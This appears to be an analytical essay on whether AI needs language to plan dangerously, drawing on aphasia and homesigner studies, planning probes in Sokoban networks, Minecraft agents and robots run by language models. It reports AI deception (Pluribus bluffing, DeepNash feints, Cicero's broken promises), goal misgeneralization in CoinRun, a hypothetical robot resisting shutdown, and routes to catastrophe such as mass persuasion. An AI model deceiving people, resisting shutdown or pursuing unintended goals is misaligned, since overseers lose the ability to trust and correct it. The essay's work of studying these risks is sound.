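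Pope's argument is stronger for the part of the gap that culture explains. A model trained on human text has already received most of what separates a modern adult from someone raised alone, so developers can't expect to gain all of that again. But AI systems may have their own bottleneck. A model's weights normally stay fixed in use, so much of what it works out in one conversation is lost, as an animal's knowledge is lost when it dies. If developers found a reliable way to keep what models work out and combine it across millions of conversations, progress could speed up sharply for a reason much like the one Pope gives.

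Such a system wouldn't necessarily need language to pass on what it had learned. People have to put their knowledge into words or demonstrations because they can't copy one brain into another. Developers can copy a trained network exactly, whether it writes essays or plays Go, and can train many copies together by combining the adjustments each one makes. Machines may therefore be able to accumulate knowledge without language, even if cumulative culture in people required it. A Go program would still lack the knowledge about people and institutions that text provides.

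## Whether people can reason and plan without language

To learn whether people can reason and plan without language, researchers can study adults who have lost language after a stroke and deaf children who grow up without learning any. If these people can reason and plan, a machine might not need language to do so either.

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, argue that people mainly use language to share thoughts they could have without it. They accept that language transformed human culture by letting people pass on what they know, but they think it reflects the sophistication of human thinking rather than producing it. Lupyan and colleagues think language changes how people think, because learning it gives them abstractions they would otherwise lack. Watumull, in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, goes further,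 arguing that language creates thoughts, which people primarily communicate to themselves. His argument draws on linguistic theory and the philosophy of art, so experiments bear on it less directly.

The other two positions are easier to test. If some kind of thinking requires language, the brain's language areas should be active whenever people do it, and people who lose their language should lose that ability too.

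### What the brain's language areas do

Researchers find a person's language areas by comparing the brain's response to sentences with its response to something similar but meaningless, such as a list of nonsense words. The areas are mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes. They respond to speech, writing and sign, and are active when people either understand or produce language. Because they respond to both word meanings and grammar, they should be active during any thinking that uses either.

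Fedorenko and colleagues report that the brain's language areas show little activity while people do arithmetic, solve logic problems, hold information in mind or work out what someone else is thinking. Even reading computer code barely involves them. A different network handles many kinds of difficult problems, including arithmetic and code, and another handles thinking about other minds.

Scans show which brain areas are active during a task, but not which ones are necessary for it. Coetzee, Johnson and colleagues (*Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning*, 2022) therefore used magnetic pulses to suppress part of Broca's area, a region long associated with language, in 15 adults. Afterwards, the participants were worse at judging whether pairs of sentences like "Y gave X to Z" and "Z was given X by Y" meant the same thing. They were not significantly worse at judging pairs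 like "If X or Y then not Z" and "If Z then not X and not Y". This supports Fedorenko and colleagues, but less strongly than it seems to. They think that Broca's area plans the movements of speech and that language depends on a wide network that may have no single essential part, so the pulses probably left most of that network working.

Lupyan and colleagues accept the scan results but dispute the conclusion. They think specialised brain areas may come to handle grammar and pronunciation as people become fluent, while what people have learned through language affects how the rest of the brain works. In one of Lupyan's experiments, hearing an object's name helped people see a picture of it that they would otherwise have missed. Fedorenko and colleagues point out that language and reasoning already use separate brain areas in young children. But the scans they cite show this by about age four,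 when most children have been learning language for years.

### People who lose their language

In 2005, Rosemary Varley and colleagues tested three men who had lost most of their grammar to aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. The men had trouble working out who did what to whom in a simple sentence, but they could solve subtractions in which the order of the numbers mattered, and calculations with brackets. If people did arithmetic using the grammar of their language, the men should have failed. Varley and Michael Siegal had earlier described a man with a similar loss who could still reason about causes and about what another person wrongly believed.

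Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, studied larger groups and reached a different conclusion. They compared 37 stroke patients who had aphasia with 23 who did not, on three tests that required no speech. Patients arranged pictures to tell a story, pointed to what was missing from a drawing (such as a number on a keypad), and matched photographs of faces.

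| Test | Average score with aphasia | Average score without aphasia |
|---|---|---|
| Arranging pictures into a story | 34.8% | 60.8% |
| Finding what is missing | 49.0% | 68.5% |
| Matching faces | 81% | 84% |

Baldo and colleagues conclude that aphasia particularly affects reasoning, because the difference was statistically significant only on the story test after they adjusted for age, education, time since the stroke and injury size. However, the raw gaps on the first two tests are fairly similar, at 26 and 19.5 points. More of the patients with aphasia were clearly impaired for their age at finding what was missing (18.9%) than at arranging the pictures (13.5%). Their injuries were also, on average, more than four times as large as those of the other patients, and statistical adjustment may not fully correct for such a big difference.

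The results were stronger on a second test, in which patients sorted cards by colour, shape or number without being told which. They had to work out the rule from whether the examiner called each choice correct, and the examiner changed the rule without warning. Among 81 patients, those with aphasia completed an average of 2.6 of the six stages, compared with 4.4 for those without it. The seven patients who had the most trouble understanding words each completed at most one stage.

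That last result may explain much of the disagreement with Varley. Her patients had mainly lost grammar, and many such patients did well on Baldo and colleagues' tests too. People who still understand words may be able to talk to themselves silently, even if they can't put a sentence together aloud. Patients who have lost the meanings of words probably can't talk to themselves this way. They are also rarer and much harder to test, because the researcher has to find a way to explain the task to them.

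Other studies connect reasoning with word meanings. *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language* (Gainotti, 2021) describes patients with aphasia who could sort pictures into fruit or red things almost normally, but had much more trouble choosing the picture that belonged to both groups, such as a cherry. In a study by Lupyan and Daniel Mirman, patients had particular difficulty with groups that share only one feature, such as green things. The worse they were at naming objects, the more difficulty they had. A word like "green" may help people hold on to one feature and ignore the rest. But Gainotti cautions that his group's results, including those from the sorting task, don't prove that losing word meanings causes the trouble with concepts. Patients who had lost word meanings also tended to do badly on puzzles made of abstract patterns, which don't draw on stored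 knowledge of objects.

One person who has an ability without language is better evidence that the ability doesn't require language than any group average. One of Baldo and colleagues' patients with severe comprehension problems scored 70% on the story test, above the average for patients without aphasia. Baldo and colleagues say that language supports difficult reasoning but may not be indispensable to it. This view is much closer to Fedorenko and colleagues' position than the titles of the two papers suggest.

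Evidence also suggests that fluent language doesn't guarantee good reasoning. Fedorenko and colleagues mention people with brain damage who speak normally but struggle to solve problems, and people with genetic conditions such as Williams syndrome, whose language is much better than their reasoning. Their other example, Down syndrome, is less convincing, because many people with it have particular trouble with grammar.

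### Keeping healthy people from talking to themselves

Researchers can interfere with inner speech in healthy adults by having them repeat nonsense syllables or someone else's words while they work on a problem. They compare this with a wordless task, such as tapping a rhythm, to check that any effect isn't just distraction. Baldo and colleagues cite several studies, including their own, in which speaking disrupted reasoning much more than tapping did. These experiments are better evidence about causes than a comparison of stroke patients, because the researchers decide who speaks and who taps.

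In the best-known experiment of this kind, in 1999, Linda Hermer-Vazquez, Elizabeth Spelke and Alla Katsnelson hid an object in a corner of a rectangular room with one coloured wall. Adults turned around with their eyes closed until they lost their bearings, then tried to find the object. The diagonally opposite corner had the same shape, so they had to combine the room's shape with the wall's colour, as in "left of the blue wall". They normally did this easily, but while repeating a recorded passage they often searched the opposite corner. Clapping a rhythm did not have this effect.

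Later work weakened the conclusion that people need language to combine the two kinds of information. Kristin Ratliff and Nora Newcombe found that language was helpful but not crucial. Judith Bek, Varley and colleagues gave a version of the task to five people with aphasia and concluded that they didn't need language for it. Similarly, people who repeated speech during Baudouin Forgeot d'Arc and Franck Ramus's wordless test about other people's beliefs did worse than usual but still better than chance.

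How much people rely on inner speech also seems to depend on habit. Baldo and colleagues cite research in which inner speech helped European Americans with nonverbal reasoning but could get in the way for East Asian Americans. That would be hard to explain if people could reason only in inner speech.

### Learning an ability and using it

The three men in Varley's study had learned arithmetic before they lost their grammar, probably from teachers who explained it in words. Their success shows that people can do arithmetic without grammar, but not that they could learn it that way. Similarly, someone may need an instructor's spoken directions to learn to drive, but later drive for hours without saying or thinking a word.

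The distinction between using an ability and acquiring it resolves much of the dispute. Fedorenko and colleagues' evidence is mainly about using abilities, while Lupyan and colleagues' most important claims are about acquiring them. Aphasia usually affects people who have already had decades of language, so studying it can't show whether they needed language to learn what they can still do. Scans of healthy adults have the same limitation, as do experiments that block inner speech, since a person repeating "ba ba ba" still knows what "left" means.

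To study acquisition, researchers need people who never had language. Among deaf people, homesigners come closest. They can't hear the language around them and have never learned a sign language, so they communicate with family and friends through their own gestures.

### Counting without number words

In *Number without a language model* (2011), Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues tested four adult homesigners in Nicaragua. All four had jobs and could recognise coins and notes and compare their values. The tests included laying out as many discs as the experimenter had, and knocking on the experimenter's fist as many times as the experimenter had knocked on theirs. The homesigners were right 93% of the time for numbers up to three but 33% for larger ones. Hearing Nicaraguans without schooling got 91% of the larger numbers right, and deaf users of American Sign Language got 94%.

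The homesigners' wrong answers were usually close. One of them, retelling a story about ten sheep, held up nine fingers. They also understood that a set has an exact size. When the experimenter put objects in a box and showed the number on her fingers, they repeated her gesture if she only stirred the objects, and changed it if she took one out. But they lacked a reliable way to find the number. Even when the experimenter's discs stayed in view, they didn't pair them off one by one with their own.

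Gibson and Piantadosi, who later wrote the 2024 paper with Fedorenko, and Benjamin Pitt found something similar among the Tsimane' of Bolivia. Tsimane' adults vary in how many number words they know. *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range* (2022) reports that each of the 30 adults tested could match numbers exactly only as far as they could count. The researchers concluded that language makes concepts of large exact numbers possible.

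Gibson told Medical Xpress (2022) that the symbols don't have to be words and that fingers could work too. Spaepen and colleagues likewise suggest that written digits, tallies or an abacus might be enough. The two camps therefore agree about most of the facts, despite the apparent conflict with the 2024 paper. People need some system of symbols to represent seventeen exactly, and they usually get it by learning a language. Fedorenko and colleagues don't count this as thinking in language, because using a symbol such as "9" doesn't have to involve the brain's language areas.

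### Knowing what others believe

An AI system that deceives people needs some idea of what they believe, so the evidence about beliefs is more relevant to AI's danger than the evidence about numbers. In *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, Gagne and Coppola (2017) tested whether a lifetime of watching people is enough to learn that others can be mistaken.

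Each participant saw plates with one, two and four biscuits, picked the plate with four, and found that those biscuits were ceramic. Then someone who hadn't seen this came in, and the participant earned a small payment for predicting which plate the newcomer would choose. The right answer was the plate with four, because the newcomer would think the biscuits were real. A second test used a matchbox with a key hidden inside.

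| Group | Language | Average schooling | Passed biscuit test | Passed matchbox test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | Their own gestures | 0.5 years | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Nicaraguan signers | A new sign language, from ages 2 to 5 | 10.5 years | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Hearing Spanish speakers | Spanish, from birth | 0.4 years | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The homesigners predicted that the newcomer would act on what they themselves knew. They made sensible choices in the practice rounds, so they understood the game. They also knew which picture a person across the table could see, and that a photograph of a toy duck would still show the duck after someone had swapped the toy for a truck. Their difficulty seems to have been specific to false beliefs.

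However, the groups are very small. Even if all 18 participants had been equally likely to pass the biscuit test, there would have been about a one in nine chance that the 11 who failed included all four homesigners. Half of the Spanish speakers also failed, so having a full language isn't enough to pass.

Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas found better evidence that words matter when they studied the first users of Nicaraguan Sign Language in the 2000s. Over two years, as these adults learned more signs for thinking and knowing, they became better at predicting what a mistaken person would do. But five of the signers in Gagne and Coppola's study had not improved since taking the same kind of test ten years earlier. Adults may be able to learn about false beliefs from new words, but the evidence conflicts.

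### What else people miss when they have no language

Homesigners lack much more than words and grammar. Nobody can tell them in any detail what happened at the market, why a cousin is angry or why an idea of theirs is mistaken. Most have little schooling and no community that shares their gestures. Gagne and Coppola chose their comparison groups to separate some of these influences. The Spanish speakers had almost no schooling either, so schooling alone can't explain why they did better. But both comparison groups had a community that shared their language, which the homesigners lacked.

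The case of "Chelsea", a deaf American woman whom Baldo and colleagues describe, shows how hard it is to separate the effects of lacking language from those of lacking schooling. She had a supportive family but no schooling, and no language until she got hearing aids at 32. She then learned many words but very little grammar. On a set of visual puzzles, she solved every item that required completing a pattern but only 20% of those that required comparing relations. She also did badly at arranging pictures into stories, although she was good at jigsaws and at copying designs with blocks. Baldo and colleagues argue that a lack of schooling would have lowered all her scores, but it could have lowered only some of them, because school may give children more practice with picture stories than with jigsaws.

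Missing out on language early may even harm abilities that don't depend on it. Infants, fish and horses can keep track of up to three objects. Yet *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* (2025) reports that deaf and hard-of-hearing children who learned their first language late were worse at this. The adult homesigners did well with these small numbers, so perhaps the children were only delayed. Either way, when someone without early language fails a test, we can't assume the test requires language.

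Success without language is easier to interpret than failure. Fedorenko and colleagues note that people who grew up without language can still learn some mathematics, compare relations and follow chains of cause and effect, though some of these abilities develop late. Before she had any language, Chelsea did household chores and looked after younger siblings. The homesigners worked for a living. These activities require planning, probably more than a raven needs to save a bottle cap. But none of these studies measured how far ahead people without language can plan, and the people in them had some ways to communicate. Chelsea's family used pointing and mime, and some homesigners' gestures have a simple grammar.

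### What carries over to machines

An AI system that learned from text may be able to reason without words, as Varley's patients did. A model that reasons in internal vectors, without writing out its steps, may still be using what it learned from language. Assessing what such a system can do therefore requires examining what it was trained on as well as what it writes.

A system that never had text would need another source for the abstractions that people get from language. Engineers have already provided one for exact numbers. A computer stores 17 as a pattern of binary digits and can add to it without any word for it. That pattern is the kind of independent symbol Gibson had in mind. Nobody has built in a comparable symbol for a false belief or a court's authority. A machine without text would have to learn these concepts from experience, and the homesigners' results suggest that watching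 people may not be enough.

People without language also have advantages that an untrained network lacks. They are born with a human brain and grow up among people who feed them, work beside them and want to be understood. A homesigner who holds a job shows that a person can manage without a conventional language, but not that an untrained network could learn to do so without text.

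## Planning in AI systems not trained on language

A neural network trained from random weights, without any text, can learn to plan, in some games better than any person. So far, such networks have planned only within the worlds their developers trained them in, usually a board game, a video game or a simulated room. Nobody has settled whether this limit comes from the lack of text or from how small those worlds were.

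### Planning by explicit search

DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its programmers supplied the rules and a search procedure, and its neural network learned the rest. For any position, the network gives each legal move a probability, which serves as a first guess about where to look, and estimates who will win. The program then chooses a move like this:

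1. It starts from the current position and follows promising moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined.
2. The network estimates who would win from there.
3. The program adds that estimate to the running average of every move along the way.
4. It repeats the process, 800 times per move during AlphaZero's training, and favours the move it tried most often.

"Promising" has a precise meaning. At each position, the search follows the move with the highest score:

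score = average result + c × first guess × √N ÷ (1 + n)

N is the number of times the search has passed through the position, n is the number of times it then tried this move, and c controls how much it explores. Suppose c is 1 and N is 100. Move A has averaged 0.60 over 80 tries and had a first guess of 0.5, so it scores 0.60 + 0.5 × 10 ÷ 81, or about 0.66. Move B has averaged 0.40 over 3 tries and had a first guess of 0.2, so it scores 0.40 + 0.2 × 10 ÷ 4 = 0.90, and the search tries B next. If B still averages 0.40 after 16 more tries, its score drops to about 0.51 and the search goes back to A.

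After each game, training moves the network's first guesses towards the moves the search selected, and its estimates of the outcome towards the actual result. The next search then starts from better guesses.

AlphaZero needs the rules to work out where each move leads. Its successor MuZero learns to predict this instead. It turns the board or screen into a list of numbers and learns to predict how an action would change the list, what reward would follow and how the game would end. It then searches through these predicted lists. The numbers don't have to describe the board, as long as MuZero can use them to predict whatever affects winning. This makes learning efficient, but the model includes nothing from outside the game.

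### Plans inside a network with no search built in

AlphaZero clearly plans, because programmers wrote its search procedure. It is harder to tell whether a network can learn to plan without being given a search procedure or a world model. The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into the wrong corner can make the puzzle impossible. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network on Sokoban by reinforcement learning alone. It played very well, and even better when it had extra time before its first move. This suggests planning, but a large collection of learned habits might have produced the same behaviour.

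*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined such a network with linear probes, simple formulas that predict one fact from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the player would later step there and from which direction, and another predicted whether a box would leave that square and in which direction. Each probe had only 160 parameters, too few to solve the puzzle by itself. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, so the network must already have computed much of the answer. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

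To test whether the plan they could read affected what the network did, Bush and colleagues altered it. They made 200 puzzles with a short route, which the player normally took, and a long one. Then they changed the network's activity for squares on the short route to mean "never step here" and added a nudge towards the long route. The player now solved the puzzle by the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on which layer they changed. Rerouting a box in the same way worked 56% to 81% of the time. Random changes of similar size worked at most 34% of the time.

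Extra computation improved the network's plans. When the researchers held the player still for five moves, the network got 15 more rounds of computation, and the plans the probes read more closely matched the path it eventually took. During training, the network began to benefit from such pauses at about the same time as the probes became able to read its plans.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used harder puzzles. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, and six extra thinking steps raised the network's success rate by 4.7%. The network had also learned to gain thinking time by sometimes walking in circles before a move it couldn't undo, and its plan changed 60% faster while it did. On these puzzles, altering a step of the plan moved the box as intended only about half the time.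 The network tended not to follow changes that would get a box stuck, and when the researchers stopped interfering, it usually found a better plan.

Researchers disagree about whether to call this search. Bush and colleagues saw several routes growing at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, which resembles a known search method. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network compares several plans and picks the best, though they had low confidence in that result. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism that fits both findings. Parts of the network store a direction of travel for each square, and learned connections extend a route from either end. When a route meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it, erasing the last few steps and letting another route grow. The network can therefore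 repair a plan while building it, and may never have to choose between finished plans.

A developer can't assume that a system doesn't plan just because nobody built a planner into it. The Sokoban work also weakens the claim that an agent's plans are readable only if it writes in sentences. But the plans were easier to find in this case because the network was small, with 1.29 million parameters, its internal grid lined up with the board, and the researchers could guess that it would represent directions on squares. A system planning a lawsuit or a power cut would have no such grid. Bush and colleagues also found planning in an agent that plays a simplified Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

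### Diamonds in Minecraft

*Minecraft* has a much bigger world than Sokoban. Players dig and build in a landscape that differs in every game. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, make a stone pickaxe to mine iron, smelt the iron, and make an iron pickaxe to mine diamonds. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Danijar Hafner and colleagues reported that their agent Dreamer was the first to do this from scratch without recordings of human play.

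Dreamer learns a world model from its own play and then practises inside the model's predictions, where mistakes have no real consequences. Once trained, it acts without searching, so it simulates outcomes mostly during training. Every Dreamer agent that Hafner and colleagues trained on Minecraft found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play. The same settings worked on more than 150 tasks, though each task needed separate training.

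Dreamer learned without human data, but the researchers rewarded it for each of 12 items on the way to a diamond, starting with the first log, and made blocks break faster. The rewards gave it the outline of the plan, and Dreamer had to learn how to carry out each part. Open-ended planning would require an agent to find the intermediate goals as well.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents a successor, Dreamer 4, that learned from recordings of people playing the game and practised only in its world model. It was the first agent to get diamonds without playing the game during training, and it used a hundredth of the data behind an earlier OpenAI agent. Getting a diamond can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 succeeded in 0.7% of attempts. That is remarkable for an agent that had never played, but too unreliable for an engineer to depend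 on.

### Bluffing without words

Sokoban boxes don't fight back. Games with opponents show that deception doesn't need language, and simple arithmetic explains why a program would learn it.

Suppose a poker pot holds $100 and one player has a winning hand half the time and a losing hand otherwise. The player may bet $100 or not bet, and the opponent, who can't see the hand, may call or fold. If the player bets only with winning hands, the opponent learns to fold every time, and the player averages $50. Now suppose the player also bets with half of the losing hands. A third of all bets are then bluffs. An opponent who calls risks $100 to win $200, and can expect to gain:

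(1/3 × $200) − (2/3 × $100) = $0

The opponent now does no better by calling than by folding, and the player averages $75 either way. A program that plays enough hands can find a mix like this from its winnings alone. Pluribus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm presented in 2019, learned six-player poker by playing against copies of itself. It learned to bluff without being taught to, and later beat elite professionals.

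In the board game Stratego, players can't see the ranks of each other's pieces. DeepMind's DeepNash (2022) learned the game by playing against itself and chooses its moves without search. In one game it chased a strong enemy piece with a weak scout, as if the scout were its strongest piece. The opponent sent a spy to capture the scout and lost the spy.

Moves like these can count as deception under Bengio and colleagues' definition, even though DeepNash may have no concept of a belief. It only needs to have learned that such a chase tends to help it win, much as jays might protect their food without understanding thieves. The rules also limit DeepNash to faking things within the game, such as the rank of a piece, so it can't fabricate a document like an invoice.

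Meta's Cicero (2022) played Diplomacy, a game of negotiation and conquest, using a planner to choose moves and a language model to write messages to the other players. Meta had tried to make Cicero honest, but Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and others documented promises it broke. Language let this strategic system deceive people in ways that DeepNash can't.

### A capable agent with the wrong goal

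CoinRun, a simple platform game, provides an older example of a different danger. An agent starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and pits, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In a 2022 paper, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with the coin always at the far right, then placed the coin elsewhere. The agent avoided the monsters and pits as skilfully as before, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

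In training, the coin had always been at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent could learn to pursue either one, a problem similar to that of the agents that kept collecting useless keys. Moving the coin in even a few percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. This works only if developers think of the ambiguity in advance, which is easy when the goal is to reach a coin but hard when it is something like running a factory well.

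CoinRun shows that an agent without language can competently pursue a goal its developers didn't intend. The agent learned to move right, which wouldn't give it power over anyone however skilled it became, so the result doesn't show that such an agent would be dangerous. Taufeeque and colleagues hope that studying how networks represent plans and objectives will help researchers detect wrong goals before they cause harm.

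### New goals and new worlds

MuZero learns each game separately and can't apply its skill at Go to chess. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (2023) generalized better. It learned by reinforcement in a simulated 3D world with a vast number of possible tasks, and received its goals as symbols, such as a code for putting one object near another. Some tasks had hidden rules about which objects combine to make new ones. The agent worked out rules it had never encountered within a few attempts, about as quickly as people did. This is the best evidence that a system can learn to handle new goals without text. But every task used the same set of objects and relations, so the new goals were only new combinations of familiar elements.

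Tests borrowed from animal research go further outside an agent's training. In the Animal-AI Olympics of 2019, AI agents searched for food in a simulated arena, and the organisers kept the test problems secret. Konstantinos Voudouris, Lucy Cheke and others later compared 30 of the agents with 52 children aged 6 to 10. The agents did about as well as the children at simple navigation, but much worse at taking detours, keeping track of food that had gone out of sight, and working out where food was by ruling out other places. Both groups did badly with tools. *Portia* spiders can take detours on their first try, so a lack of language can't explain why the agents did worse at them. In 2024 Cheke's group gave some of the tests to language models, which also did worse than children. All these systems are now out of date, but the results are a reason to be cautious about attributing skills that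 spiders have to training on text.

World models have a related weakness. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) describes tests in which world models planned how to push a T-shaped block into position. When researchers changed details such as colours, sizes and the background, even mild changes sharply reduced most models' success. Voudouris and colleagues mention a similar weakness in image classifiers, which recognise objects as well as people do until someone makes a change too small for a person to notice. In both cases, the system scores well in familiar conditions despite understanding little.

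One remedy is for the system to keep learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its model of the world. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes a partial version of this by Ying Wang, LeCun and others, a world model that adjusts during planning, for example when an object weighs less than predicted. That should help a robot handle unfamiliar lighting and loads, but it wouldn't teach it about institutions such as courts.

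### The companies betting against text

Investors have put more than $2 billion into two companies trying to build advanced AI by methods other than predicting text. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, founded one of them, Ineffable Intelligence, to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion. It has since hired three of Silver's colleagues from AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that beat leading players of the strategy game *StarCraft II*. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) describes a deal for computing power to build what the company calls "superlearners". Ineffable has not yet shown publicly that its method works outside the kinds of game Silver is known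 for.

LeCun's AMI Labs had about a dozen staff and no product in early June 2026, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). The Next Web reports that LeCun expects the first uses to be industrial, such as controlling factories and engines. A system like that could do damage without being very general, because it would directly control heavy equipment.

The technology still plans slowly and not far ahead. V-JEPA 2-AC, which Meta released in 2025 while LeCun worked there, applies his method to a robot arm whose goal is given as a picture. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) puts its planning time at about 16 seconds per action, compared with about 4 minutes for a model that predicts every pixel. A dragonfly's chase takes about 0.4 seconds. The same survey describes a newer model in this family that handles scenes where something is hidden from view. Its accuracy was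 0.77 when predicting five steps ahead, compared with 0.53 for a rival of similar size.

LeCun also thinks such systems are safer. In VentureBeat's *three ways ai is learning to understand the physical world*, he says that people can give them goals and that "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals". This would help in a case like CoinRun, because a planner that is given its goal doesn't have to guess it from past rewards and so is less likely to confuse the coin with the end of the level. But the planner judges success by its own simplified description of the scene, and a result can match that description and still be wrong. His claim also doesn't resolve the problem Omohundro describes, in which a chess robot resists being switched off because it is pursuing the goal people gave it.

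In a talk in July 2026, Sutton criticised world models that only simulate low-level physics and said that a proper one should answer questions like "If I take this job, will I be happy?" A model that could do that would be much closer to strategic awareness than one that predicts where a bottle will land. Sutton said that nobody can build his full design yet and that human-level AI might take another 5, 10 or 20 years.

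### Robots run by language models

The most general robot controllers of late 2026 are language models, even though robots deal with weight, friction and balance, where text should matter least. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that AI can develop general planning ability without training on text.

In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model got five practice attempts and could carry over only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested on ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting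 a part onto a cart. But across all the models, only five dishes were placed in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

Much of this matches the idea that text helps most with what people write about, such as sums and melodies, and least with handling wet plates and loose cloth. Fitting the part is harder to explain this way, because it takes precise movement. Other tests suggest that cloth is becoming easier too. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports trials by the robotics company XDOF in which GPT-6.2 Astra controlled a real two-armed robot. The model averaged 41.2% over 16 tasks, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, and it spread out a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts.

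Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many robot tests. Language models rank first and second, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots, but they are still slow and expensive. On one set of real robots, the best language model finished only one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each success took about 30 minutes and cost about $115.

Training on text may not fully explain how well language models control robots. They usually do so by writing code, and across 21 models Playground found that better coders were generally better with robots (rank correlation 0.81). But Astra did far better than its coding skill predicted. Playground suspects that developers have begun training their models specifically for robots, though it can't confirm this from public results. If so, some of the recent gain comes from practice with robots. The leading models'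 training on images may also help.

In earlier tests by Anthropic, language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that already knew how to move. Google DeepMind uses a similar arrangement. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents a vision-language-action model, which produces movements from camera images and instructions in words. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, one model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands of a humanoid robot that sorted metal brackets. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the robot succeeded 96% of the time, but the company hasn't disclosed how many attempts it made or how long they took.

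None of these results compares a system trained on text with an equally well-funded one that wasn't. Even π0, the dedicated robot model that Playground uses as its baseline, started from a model trained on images and text. The robot results therefore show that training on text is currently the easiest way to get a broadly capable robot, but not that it is the only way.

### An experiment that could settle the matter

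A fair test would train systems that differ only in whether they had text. The computing cost of training a large network is roughly:

operations = 6 × parameters × pieces of data

An experiment could compare two networks, each with 10 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion pieces of data, which would take about 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations per network. The first would learn entirely from video, robot recordings and simulated worlds. The second would learn from the same mix, but with half of it replaced by text. Both would then get the same reinforcement learning on the same tasks. The researchers would have to remove speech, subtitles and street signs from the videos, or the first network would pick up some language.

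A third network, trained on computer-generated arithmetic and logic instead of text, would help separate the effect of language from that of symbols in general. If it did as well as the second, the benefit would come from symbols, as it seems to for counting, and natural language would be just one source of them.

The tests would use no words, and researchers would show each goal as a picture. Some tests would resemble those for animals, such as detours and hidden food. Others would cover tasks that Lupyan and colleagues expect text-free systems to struggle with, including a version of the biscuit test for false beliefs, acted out on a screen. The test most relevant to danger would give the agent a long project in a simulated town, where other characters can switch it off, lend it equipment or refuse to help. Researchers could then see whether the agent plans around those characters' power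 over it.

If the text-free network did as well on every task, language would not be necessary for dangerous planning, even as training data. If it did worse only on tasks that involve other minds and institutions, text would look like the main source of strategic awareness, and text-free planners would be safer in that respect. The researchers would also need to repeat the experiment with networks of several sizes. If the gap shrank as the networks grew, that would mean larger networks can learn from video and practice what smaller ones need text to learn. A constant gap would suggest that text teaches something that video and practice do not.

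The closest test so far is a small comparison in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. Agents that learned to imitate human Minecraft play did better when they started from Dreamer 4's world model than when they started from Gemma 3, a Google model trained on text and images. But Dreamer 4's model had an obvious advantage because it had learned from Minecraft itself, and Minecraft has no banks, courts or overseers for an agent to understand.

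## Which routes to catastrophe need language

No AI system trained without text has yet planned far outside the worlds its developers built for it. But many harms don't require such a planner, because a person can do the planning. We therefore examine each route to catastrophe step by step. Language is required at a step if an AI system couldn't do its part without it, helpful if it makes the step easier, and irrelevant if it makes no difference. We consider only whether the AI system needs language, because human attackers can all use it already.

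### Mass persuasion

To cause a catastrophe by persuasion, an AI system would have to reach a great many people, hold their attention, change their minds, get them to act, and preserve the result when opponents responded. Changing minds by argument requires language, but a recommendation system trained only on clicks can reach millions of people without any language ability, by selecting which human-written posts they see.

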